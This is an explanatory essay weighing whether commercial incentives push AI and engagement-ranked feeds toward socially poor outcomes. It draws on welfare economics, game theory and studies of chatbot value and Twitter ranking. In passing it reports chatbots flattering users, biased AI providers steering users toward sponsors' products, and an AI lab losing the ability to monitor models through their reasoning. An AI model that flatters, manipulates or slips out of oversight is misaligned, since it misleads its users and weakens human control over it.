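# Whether optimising AI for profit, engagement and competitive advantage locks societies into suboptimal outcomes

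## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as a suboptimal outcome?

Critics of the AI industry often argue that societies get less from AI than they could because companies build it to earn revenue, hold people's attention or beat competitors. On this view, AI systems do these narrow jobs well, but societies miss larger gains that would require many people and institutions to change together, and the arrangement gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. The argument draws partly on welfare economics, which has studied for about a century why individually sensible choices can produce bad collective results, and partly on AI safety research on alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue the right goals.

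Optimising an AI system means adjusting it to make a chosen number, the objective, as high as possible. For example, a social network may rank posts using a model that estimates, from a post and a user's history, how likely that user is to click, reply or keep watching. During training, a program repeatedly compares these estimates with what users did and adjusts the model's many internal values to improve the estimates. This training only makes the model more accurate. The network pushes for more activity afterwards, by putting the posts with the highest estimates at the top and by testing new versions of the product on a fraction of users and keeping those that raise time spent or revenue.

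Engagement consists of clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. It tracks the income of a company that sells advertising rather closely, but is a much rougher guide to whether the user's time was well spent.

Economics offers two ways to judge the result. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Total surplus is everyone's gains from a change minus everyone's losses, measured in money. Suppose a new ranking system earns a company 6, is worth 3 to its users and costs bystanders 5, perhaps because false rumours spread faster. The bystanders' loss is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Total surplus rises by 4, but the change is not a Pareto improvement because the bystanders lose. If their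 loss were 12, total surplus would fall by 3. The company gains 6 in both cases, so it launches the system in both if profit alone decides.

### What the critics say

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Civilization Research Institute, makes the broadest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), an interview with the podcaster Nate Hagens. He distinguishes narrow goals from wide ones. A narrow goal concerns few people, a short period and a handful of measurements. His example is an organisation that fights world hunger and whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they can also ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Staff who refuse to use them for that reason may lose their funding, so the damage can happen without anyone intending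 harm. Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so more intelligence in the service of narrow goals means more damage to whatever those goals leave out. Every company and army can use AI to pursue the goals it already has, which is why he calls AI an "accelerant" of other dangers.

Hagens asked whether profit was the goal of the AI or of the people who control it. Schmachtenberger answered that an AI has whatever goal its developers give it, but that the developers work for an organisation, and a public company has to turn its work into profit. He suggested that if Facebook had not depended on advertising, the same technology could have served psychological development or contact across political divides. This thought experiment leaves open whether such a network would have kept its users.

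A manufacturer that paid the full environmental cost of its materials would price itself out of the market unless its competitors paid too. As Schmachtenberger puts it, "either everybody has to, or nobody can". He calls this a multipolar trap and sees agreement as the way out, though agreements between countries are hard to check and enforce. In a later conversation, he and Hagens discuss the Sabbath as an old solution. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead and everyone else must follow or fall behind, so Sabbath law forbids it for everyone.

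Justin Rosenstein (2026), an engineer who helped create Facebook's "like" button and later founded the non-profit One Project, makes a more directly economic case in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*. He distinguishes technical alignment (does the AI do what we ask?) from economic alignment (does the economy reward asking for the right things?). If someone asks an AI for a clean house and gets one full of bleach, that is a failure of technical alignment. Rosenstein considers the like button a failure of economic alignment, because he had hoped it would connect friends but addiction was more profitable. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a system that scores well without doing the task its designers intended, and Rosenstein says corporations have been doing this since the Gilded Age.

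Rosenstein's clearest example is health. He writes that the United States spends 30 times as much on managing disease as on keeping people healthy, because treatment is profitable and prevention isn't. The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, since sick people need expensive care under any economic system. It matters more whether the next dollar would do more good in prevention. Rosenstein's remedy is "economic democracy", meaning arrangements such as participatory budgeting, community land trusts, public banks and employee ownership.

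Two months later, the media and society scholar Nick Couldry went further in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), written from the socialist left for Jacobin. He argues that when companies and states develop powerful computation almost exclusively for corporate profit, national competition and abstract efficiency, a deep conflict with human ends is inevitable. His main evidence is a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki reported that the company was losing its ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Yet he proposed only to pace the development of AI that improves itself because, he argued, a company has no other way to stay at the frontier. The post is a good first-hand description of competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that the conflict is inevitable. Couldry himself reports that three weeks later OpenAI pulled a model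 it had been about to release.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier had already made a finer distinction that August, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in Schneier on Security. An AI assistant for doctors, for example, could free a doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens. The distinction is not always clear. Schneier lists chatbots' tendency to flatter their users as a technological problem, but explains it by the developers' choice to train models that please. Still, the distinction lets him reach conclusions quite unlike Couldry's. Couldry thinks the reported loss of oversight is reason enough to stop developing current models, while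 Schneier opposes slowing AI down and wants to change the rules around it through taxes, antitrust enforcement, duties to people other than majority shareholders, and charges for energy and environmental costs. He cites Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers with licensed data, as evidence that there is another way to develop AI.

Rosenstein and Couldry both speak of misalignment, which can mean two different things. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effect on others, and socially aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. They give the example of a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement and finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed,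 direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. If he learns of the effect and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but better engineering helps only in the first.

The critics mostly object to the second Mark. More recently, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) generalises this objection. It argues that alignment at one level does not carry over to the next, so individually well-behaved systems can still be harmful collectively once they interact with one another and with institutions.

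### The four premises

Taken apart, the argument rests on four premises.

1. Commercial objectives diverge from social value. What raises revenue, engagement or market share often fails to make people better off, or makes them worse off.
2. Competition makes firms pursue those objectives anyway. A firm that sees the divergence cannot act on it alone without losing customers, investors or position.
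3. Large system-wide opportunities go unpursued. Some gains would need changes in many places at once, or would bring benefits that nobody could sell, and firms leave them alone.
4. The result is hard to leave. People and firms stay where they are even after a better arrangement becomes available, a condition that economists call lock-in.

Someone could accept some of these premises and reject others, and the practical conclusion would change accordingly. If commercial objectives diverge from social value but competition is weak, a well-meaning board of directors could fix the problem. If competition is fierce but the outcome is easy to leave, the damage may be temporary. The premise about missed opportunities is the hardest to test, because it concerns things that have not happened. Rosenstein relies mainly on the first premise and Couldry on the first two, while Schmachtenberger needs all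 four. Schneier accepts the first, but his Swiss example, Apertus, counts against the strongest reading of the third, because a group of public bodies, rather than a firm, did pursue the alternative. Its existence does not show that it can draw users away from commercial models.

### Four ways of ending up worse off

"Suboptimal" covers several situations with different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

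The simplest case involves a single decision-maker. For example, a company might choose how its product ranks content and how it charges. The present design scores 5 on whatever the company cares about. Changing the ranking alone would lower the score to 3, changing the charges alone would lower it to 2, and changing both would raise it to 9. A team that tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get past 5. The present design is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a much better design exists. Because no interests conflict, no law or treaty is necessary. The company needs either to test larger changes or to find an investor willing to fund it through a temporary fall in the score.

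People also use the term more loosely. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) describes a patient who treats back pain with painkillers, which is "locally optimal" because the pain stops, but disastrous because the underlying injury gets worse. Chang criticises social media in the same way, because engagement is an objective with too short a time horizon and takes too few people into account. But a wider search would just find the patient stronger painkillers, since the fault lies in the objective, which the first premise covers.

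The next two situations require at least two parties, and economists describe them with small games like those in CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of a free online textbook. In a coordination failure, two organisations both use system A and get a payoff of 2 each. If both switched to system B, they would get 3 each. If only one switches, it gets 0 because it has nobody to work with, and the other still gets 2. In a social dilemma, two firms each decide whether to hold back, for example by chasing attention less aggressively. If both hold back, they get 3 each. If only one does, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. If neither does, they get 2 each.

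| | Neither moves | One moves alone | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure (to move is to switch from A to B) | 2 each | mover 0, other 2 | 3 each |
| Social dilemma (to move is to hold back) | 2 each | mover 1, other 4 | 3 each |

The first and last columns alone don't distinguish these games. In both, each party gets 2 but would get 3 if both moved. The games differ in what one party would do if it were sure that the other was about to move. In the coordination game it would move too, to get 3 instead of 2, but in the social dilemma it would stay put and get 4 instead of 3.

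So the coordination failure persists mostly because each party doubts that the other will switch. If a party thinks the other will switch with probability p, switching is worth 3p to it on average and staying is worth 2, so it switches once p exceeds two-thirds. In a classroom experiment from CORE Econ, students apply the same reasoning to firms whose decision to invest depends on what they expect each other to do. A credible announcement or a common deadline can be enough to get both parties to switch, and nobody has to enforce the result afterwards, because a party that went back to A would be worse off.

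A promise achieves nothing in the social dilemma, because each firm gains 1 by breaking its word whether or not the other keeps to the deal. According to CORE Econ's *Climate negotiations*, the ways out are some combination of social norms, regard for other people's wellbeing and suitable institutions. The numbers above determine how strong each would have to be. If an institution fines any firm that fails to hold back, a fine above 1 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other firm does. Regard for others works if each firm gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own. A norm can sustain restraint if the firms meet repeatedly, each answers a breach by never holding back again, and the next round matters to them at least half as much as the present one. Schmachtenberger's manufacturers are in a game of this type, so the agreement he hopes for would also need enforcement.

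In the last situation, a firm can't charge for the full benefit of what it makes. Suppose a project costs 4 and is worth 10 to society, but its maker can collect only 3 in revenue. The maker would lose 1, so a profit-seeking firm declines, and society forgoes a net gain of 6. This can happen even if the firm has no rivals and recognises the project's value. Economists call the share that the maker can collect, here 30 per cent, appropriability. A subsidy of a little over 1 would make the project profitable, or a public body could pay for the work, as the Swiss institutions did. Rosenstein's case for prevention has this form, and so does Korinek and Balwit's example of an AI tool for scientific discovery that is worth far more to the world than to its developer. The opposite problem is a harm that nobody has to pay for, like the polarisation in the story of Mark, and the corresponding remedy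 is a tax, legal liability or a ban.

### By whose standard?

In both two-party games, 3 each is better than 2 each on any measure if only the two parties matter. Usually other people matter too, and a race that all its participants would like to escape may still be good for everyone else. Two shops that compete on price are also in a social dilemma, because both would earn more if both kept prices high, but that would be a cartel and their customers would pay more. Korinek and Balwit note that when one AI company improves its system and takes market share from another, it imposes a large externality on its competitor, and that societies accept this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law.

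Once everyone counts, different standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a company replaces part of its workforce with an AI system. The owners gain 50, customers gain 30 through lower prices, and the displaced workers lose 40. Total surplus rises by 40, so by that standard the change is good and blocking it would be suboptimal. It is not a Pareto improvement, because the workers are worse off. It would become one if the owners paid the workers 45, leaving the owners with a gain of 5, the customers with 30 and the workers with 5. Total surplus would still rise by 40, with or without the payment. Under a third standard, which economists name after the philosopher John Rawls, only the welfare of the worst-off members of society matters. If the displaced workers are among the poorest, the change fails this standard unless they are compensated.

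One can also ask for people's considered preferences, meaning what they would want with good information and time to reflect. Some of the workers may value the job for much more than its wage, while others may be glad to see it go. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a great deal of value but eliminates some jobs "may well be worth implementing".

No formula removes this kind of disagreement. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so voting on pairs yields no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every general method of combining people's rankings has problems of this sort, unless one person dictates the result.

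War and addiction can both raise GDP. Schmachtenberger argues, more radically, that even a hundred more indicators would leave out things that matter and that a powerful optimiser could destroy. This is a sound warning about proxies, but it asks too much as a standard for judging outcomes. Every real outcome falls short of a goal that nobody can write down, so by this standard the claim that commercial AI leads to bad results would be true of any way of organising AI.

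Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially misaligned when it goes against a judgment, shared by everyone or nearly everyone, that some outcomes are worse than others. People may share such judgments even if they cannot agree on a complete ranking. By this standard, an outcome is suboptimal if almost everyone it affects would rank a feasible alternative higher. This does not settle the automation case, because owners and workers can reasonably rank the outcomes differently. A product that harms bystanders and that its own users would rather be without would be a suboptimal outcome.

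## Why might profit and competition direct AI well?

A company that wants revenue has to offer something that people will use or pay for, and those people can leave if a rival offers something better. Economists have developed this observation into several precise arguments, which bear mostly on two of the critics' premises: that commercial objectives diverge from social value, and that large opportunities go unpursued. The arguments also suggest that competition can restrain firms that would like to behave badly, although Schmachtenberger sees it as a trap for those that would like to behave well.

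### The first welfare theorem

The best-known formal result is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It concerns a market in equilibrium, where supply matches demand at the going prices. Even if everyone acts only in their own interest, no Pareto improvement remains when four conditions hold: every buyer and seller is too small to influence prices, everyone knows what they are buying, there is a market for everything people care about, and there are no externalities.

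To prove this, suppose some rearrangement of the economy would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have bought something just as good and had money left over. So the rearranged economy would produce goods worth more, at market prices, than the present one does. Some firm could then raise its profit by producing them, which is impossible in equilibrium because every firm already makes as much profit as it can. The argument fails if Ann doesn't know that the other basket is better, or if her neighbour suffers from what she buys.

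AI markets come closest to meeting the condition on prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses buy access to language models, using data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found that the leading models changed often, that no single model dominated across uses, and that open-source models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. In a later version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimated that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers may switch more readily than most, but a cartel would be unlikely to produce these results.

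Still, the leading developers set their own prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that a developer that valued welfare as well as profit should charge closer to what it costs to serve one more request. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a seller with market power that charges businesses both for access to its AI and for each use. Access fees keep some businesses out of the market, and usage fees raise the costs of the rest. Displaced workers can lose twice, first when cheap AI lowers their real wages and again when the seller raises its prices.

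The theorem's other conditions fail more clearly. People often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard to judge the one they get. Hardly anyone can buy insurance against AI taking over their occupation, so a market the theorem requires is missing. Rumours that spread through a ranking system hurt people who never used it.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that meeting most of the conditions may not bring most of the benefit. Suppose an AI service costs 2 per user to run, and each user's activity costs bystanders 3. Three people value the service at 7, 4 and 3. Under perfect competition the price is 2 and all three sign up. They gain 5, 2 and 1, but bystanders lose 9, so society is worse off by 1. A monopolist would charge 7 and serve only the first person, for a profit of 5. Bystanders would lose 3, leaving society better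 off by 2. More competition makes things worse here because it increases sales of a harmful product. A tax of 3 per user would solve the problem without a monopoly.

So the theorem is more useful as a checklist of conditions than as a defence of AI markets, because it does not establish that they work well. Anyone who thinks a market produces a bad result should be able to name the condition that fails, and identifying it often suggests a remedy.

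### Why nobody can see the best arrangement

The theorem describes an economy that has already settled down. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy could find a good arrangement in the first place. He argued that the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew everybody's preferences and all the available resources, but nobody does. Much of this information is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, an unused skill or a half-empty ship. A central authority can't gather it as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

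The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek thought prices could make up for this. If tin becomes scarce, because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to.

This argument seriously challenges the premise about missed opportunities. A critic who says that society is stuck at a local optimum claims to know that a better arrangement exists some distance away. On Hayek's account, nobody can work that out from above. Somebody has to try it, and firms that start from different places and risk their own money can try many things at once. In the earlier example, the company whose design scored 5 could reach 9 only by changing its ranking and its charges together. A newcomer has no existing product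 to protect and can launch with both changes.

Hayek's argument has limits, though. If a tin mine poisons a river and pays nothing for it, tin will be too cheap and manufacturers will use too much of it. Prices are also a poor guide to coordinated change. While everyone uses system A, a company selling system B sees only weak demand, even if all its potential customers would be happier if they switched together. Hayek accepted that prices adjust imperfectly, and that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best *scientific* knowledge.

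Hayek's argument supports having many independent decision-makers, which is not quite an argument for profit. The Swiss institutions that built Apertus were also trying something on their own initiative. Hayek's argument doesn't favour leaving decisions to a few dominant companies either. He described handing planning over to organised industries as a halfway house that few people like once they see it.

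### How much of the value reaches users?

Firms that find valuable things to make may keep only a small share of the value. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 per cent of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity with profits across the non-farm business economy. If innovators had kept most of the gains, profits would have grown far more than they did. His estimates imply that innovators kept about 7 per cent at first, and that these extra profits then shrank by about a fifth each year.

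Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century, so a particular AI company could keep much more. It also depends on separating the profits of innovation from ordinary returns on capital, which company accounts don't do. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) used data on individual US firms and found that research and development returned about four times as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. That ratio measures something different from Nordhaus's share, and it suggests a much larger private reward. On either figure, most of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. They gain from the products that firms do make, but firms also have a reason to leave some worthwhile products unmade.

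Researchers have directly estimated the consumer surplus from AI chatbots, which is what the tools are worth to users beyond what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money, chosen at random for each person from between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused at each price to estimate how much compensation users would need. In March 2026, the mean was $124.50 a month, based on 1,908 usable responses. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

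Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a higher total of $183 billion for July 2026, based on the newest survey. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the recent growth came from new users.

The mean of $124.50 is far above the median, which in March was only about $11, so half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for roughly that sum or less. About 12 per cent refused even $500, and because the calculation counts each of them at $500, they supply about $60 of the mean. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority whose true valuations nobody knows. Those valuations could be far higher than $500, or some people may have refused because the question was hypothetical and they gave up no real money by refusing.

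The data from earlier surveys are less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports that Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, but a small survey that December found a median of 52 cents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users receive much more than the companies do, because they put revenue at only $14.2 billion. That figure is the research firm Gartner's forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models in 2025. Comparing it with valuations from March 2026 probably exaggerates the gap, since revenue had time to grow in between.

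More fundamentally, the surplus is an incomplete measure of how well commercial AI serves society. The survey question ignores harm to bystanders, as the researchers acknowledge. It also asks each person about giving up chatbots while everyone else keeps them, and some people may want a product mainly because others have it. The surplus is good evidence that people are better off with chatbots than without them, but critics compare today's chatbots with those that companies might have built instead, and a different objective could have produced an even larger surplus.

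Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from American homes between 2021 and 2024 rather than asking people hypothetical questions. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the habits of the people who adopt it, they used each household's browsing before ChatGPT existed to predict how useful it would be there. Adoption increased leisure browsing and left the time spent on productive tasks unchanged. The team infers that AI made people 76 to 176 per cent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and travel planning, a range reported by Stanford University (2026). Browsing records can't show whether the extra leisure browsing made anyone happier.

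### Can rival biases cancel out?

None of this explains why a company would give honest advice when it profits from bad advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proving that a user can sometimes do almost as well with several biased AI providers as with one perfectly aligned provider.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants to sell its own drug. The version below uses made-up numbers for a patient who would do slightly better on drug X than on drug Y.

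| | Benefit to the patient | Value to the maker of X | Value to the maker of Y | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes X | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Doctor prescribes Y | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Each maker adds 2 to its own drug's score. Averaging the makers' scores adds 1 to both drugs, so the biases cancel and the drugs rank in the same order as they would if scored only on the patient's interests.

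The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions comes close to the user's. A utility function assigns a value to each action that the user might take in each possible state of the world. If the user's function is u and the providers' functions are U₁ to Uₖ, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

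for every action and every state. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the providers' functions. With two providers it is the line segment between them, and with three it is usually a triangle. The number ε measures how far the user's interests lie from the nearest point, allowing for the constant. In the drug example, ε is zero.

The providers first release their models, knowing that the user will respond. In the simplest version to analyse, the user then evaluates the models and adopts whichever is most useful. Under the theorem, in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by releasing a different model, the user gets at most 2ε less than they would from a perfectly aligned provider.

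To see why, suppose the doctor has adopted a model from the maker of Y that recommends Y to everyone. The maker of X then gets 5 for the patient in the table. If it released an honest model, the doctor would switch to that model and prescribe X, and the maker of X would get 8. It would lose nothing on patients who need Y, because they already get Y. The maker of X therefore has a selfish reason to be honest, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

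The general proof has the same form. In equilibrium, every provider must like the present outcome at least as much as the one an honest model would bring about, or it would release that model and win the user. Any weighted average of the providers' utilities must therefore be at least as high under the present outcome. One such average is within ε of the user's own utility for each of the two outcomes, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off than with the honest model.

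Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults all the models at once, provided that an aligned model could have led the user to the best action.

#### The tests

Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages of AI judgments come closer to human judgments than any single model does. In the first test, a language model playing an ordinary person with common sense stood in for the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They then created 100 "providers" by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71 per cent. An unweighted average did worse there than the best single provider. The researchers also compared real survey respondents' answers with those of nine language models,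 and again the best weighted combination came closer than any single model.

These results only partly support the condition. The ETHICS test involves no human, and the 100 providers are versions of one model given slightly different instructions. Their errors are more like random noise than like the bias of a drug company that wants sales. The theorem also requires a good fit for *every* action and state, whereas the tests measure average error.

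Collina and colleagues also simulated competition among up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider improved the user's outcome significantly. This is encouraging for markets with only a few large companies.

Even if providers' errors are random, it can take many providers to average them out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many are enough for a simple average to work when each provider aims at the user's interests and errs independently. With ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives 415. Fewer may be enough with well-chosen weights, but companies that train on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors.

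#### Where the guarantee runs out

This result depends on the providers having different interests. Suppose both drug companies value the patient's benefit but also gain 2 from any prescription, whoever makes the drug. If a patient would get 6 from rest and 5 from a drug, both companies value rest at 6 and a drug at 7, and so does every weighted average of them. If the doctor prescribes unless a model advises otherwise, neither company gains by having its model recommend rest. The best available ε is 1, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 2, and the patient loses 1. Adding a hundred companies with the same interest would not change this. Advertising gives most social networks a shared interest in keeping people using the product, which would be a bias of this kind.

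The user must also be able to judge the models. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each model behaves, draws the right conclusions from its answers and acts on them optimally. They call their analysis "highly stylized" and name this assumption as one of its main limits. A hospital that tests several models on past cases might come fairly close to meeting it, but a patient asking about an unfamiliar symptom would not, and may prefer the model whose answers sound most reassuring. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were trying several models but that most still concentrated their use on one. This at least resembles the version in which the user tests the models and then chooses.

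Finally, the theorem covers only the user's interests. If a political campaign wants the most effective misleading advertisement, competition will help it find a model that writes one. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the theorem concerns direct alignment and doesn't establish social alignment. Collina and colleagues also assume that all users want the same thing, and they leave users with differing interests to future work.

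### When competition rewards cooperation

A defender of markets could reply that competition also disciplines firms that harm others, because users abandon them or regulators step in. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) address this reply in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, where "solipsistic" describes AI that developers train as if the world would not react to it. They accept that selection can produce cooperation, but only if the parties meet repeatedly and can recognise one another, build reputations and punish bad behaviour. Selection must also work before too much damage accumulates. In markets, there are further conditions: transaction costs must be low, rights clear and externalities manageable.

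Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI deployment "systematically violates" these conditions. Intermediaries often stand between the parties, a company can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell that hides who is responsible, and harms to third parties are common. They discuss an experiment in which language models learned to cooperate when groups of them competed. But those models played a repeated game with identifiable partners and fixed rules, so the experimenters had built in the conditions that favour cooperation.

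"Systematically" seems too strong for the relationship between an AI company and its paying customers. A subscriber knows which company supplies the chatbot, uses it every week and can cancel, so a bad reputation can lose the company business, at least when it comes from faults that subscribers notice. The objection is much stronger for people outside that relationship, who often can't tell which system harmed them and have no subscription to cancel.

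Trivedi and colleagues raise a further problem that applies even when customers are satisfied. The welfare theorem and the convex hull result both take people's preferences as given, but using a product every day can change what a person wants. If it does, their choice to keep using it is weaker evidence that it serves them well.

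## Does optimising for engagement give users what they want?

Ranking a feed by predicted engagement gives users roughly what they want if the things they click on, reply to and linger over match what they say they want to see. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. Researchers have compared the two most directly on Twitter (now X).

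### How a feed ranks posts

X published the code for its main feed, "For You", in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and has updated it since. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from other accounts, selected based on what the user has responded to before. It then ranks them all with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok (X, 2026).

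For each candidate, the network estimates about sixty quantities, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. Most are probabilities: that this user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system multiplies each probability p by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In the version that JOPR describes, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score, so these figures don't mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. The system then makes adjustments, such as cutting the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter. It selects the top 50 posts and shows 35 of them, because some fail a later check on whether X should display them.

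Suppose there are three candidates, and ignore everything except likes and replies. The probabilities below are made up, but the weights are X's.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |
| A careful article from a newspaper the user follows | 20% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| A stranger's insulting post about the user's political party | 2% | 8% | (0.01 + 0.40) × 0.75 ≈ 0.31 |

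The insult ranks first, although the user is fifteen times as likely to like the photo. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the insult would come last, with a score of about 0.04. It would also come last if the user had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, because that would take 0.234 off its score before the discount. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that an earlier version of the formula also gave negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. But irritated users often reply instead.

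If this user replies, the system adds the reply to the history it uses to find and score the next candidate posts. If the estimated chance of a reply to similar posts rose from 8 to 12 per cent, those posts' score would rise to about 0.46.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party host to explain the problem. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be unable to stop eating them while the bowl is there and hope that the host will take it away. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. If it had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

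Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two sides, one impulsive and one reflective. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item in a feed and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user then goes on to the next one whether or not the reflective side wants more. They call p the content's "moreishness".

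A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. So:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects the net benefit to be negative stays away. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

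| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

A company that tries the second and third feeds sees visits double in length both times, even though one change doubles the benefit to users and the other halves it. The company can't tell from session length which change helped users. If it keeps raising moreishness because visits keep getting longer, it ends up with the feed in the last row, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it raises moreishness a little further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

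Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, in which case some moreishness is good for the user. Even then, in their example, the feed with the longest visits gives the user no net benefit. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than a short video that would have taught them the same thing. Engagement is a safe guide if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. That could be roughly true of a library of calculus tutorials, but it is hard to believe of a whole social network.

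The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare. It still fails them because it infers what they want from their behaviour, and a non-profit network that learned from clicks would fail in the same way. This weakens Schmachtenberger's suggestion that Facebook's technology could have served better ends without advertising, because the network would also have needed a better measure of what users want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths, or how long they had meant to stay. If a company learns from such answers that its feed keeps people longer than they want to stay, and changes nothing, then its incentives are a problem as well as its measurements.

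The model sides with the reflective self by assumption. Whether real feeds are closer to chips or to salad is an empirical matter.

### Angry tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this question with 806 American Twitter users, conducted in February 2023. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. Because people choose whom to follow, someone who follows angry accounts will have angry tweets in both sets, and only the difference between the sets reflects the algorithm's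 ranking.

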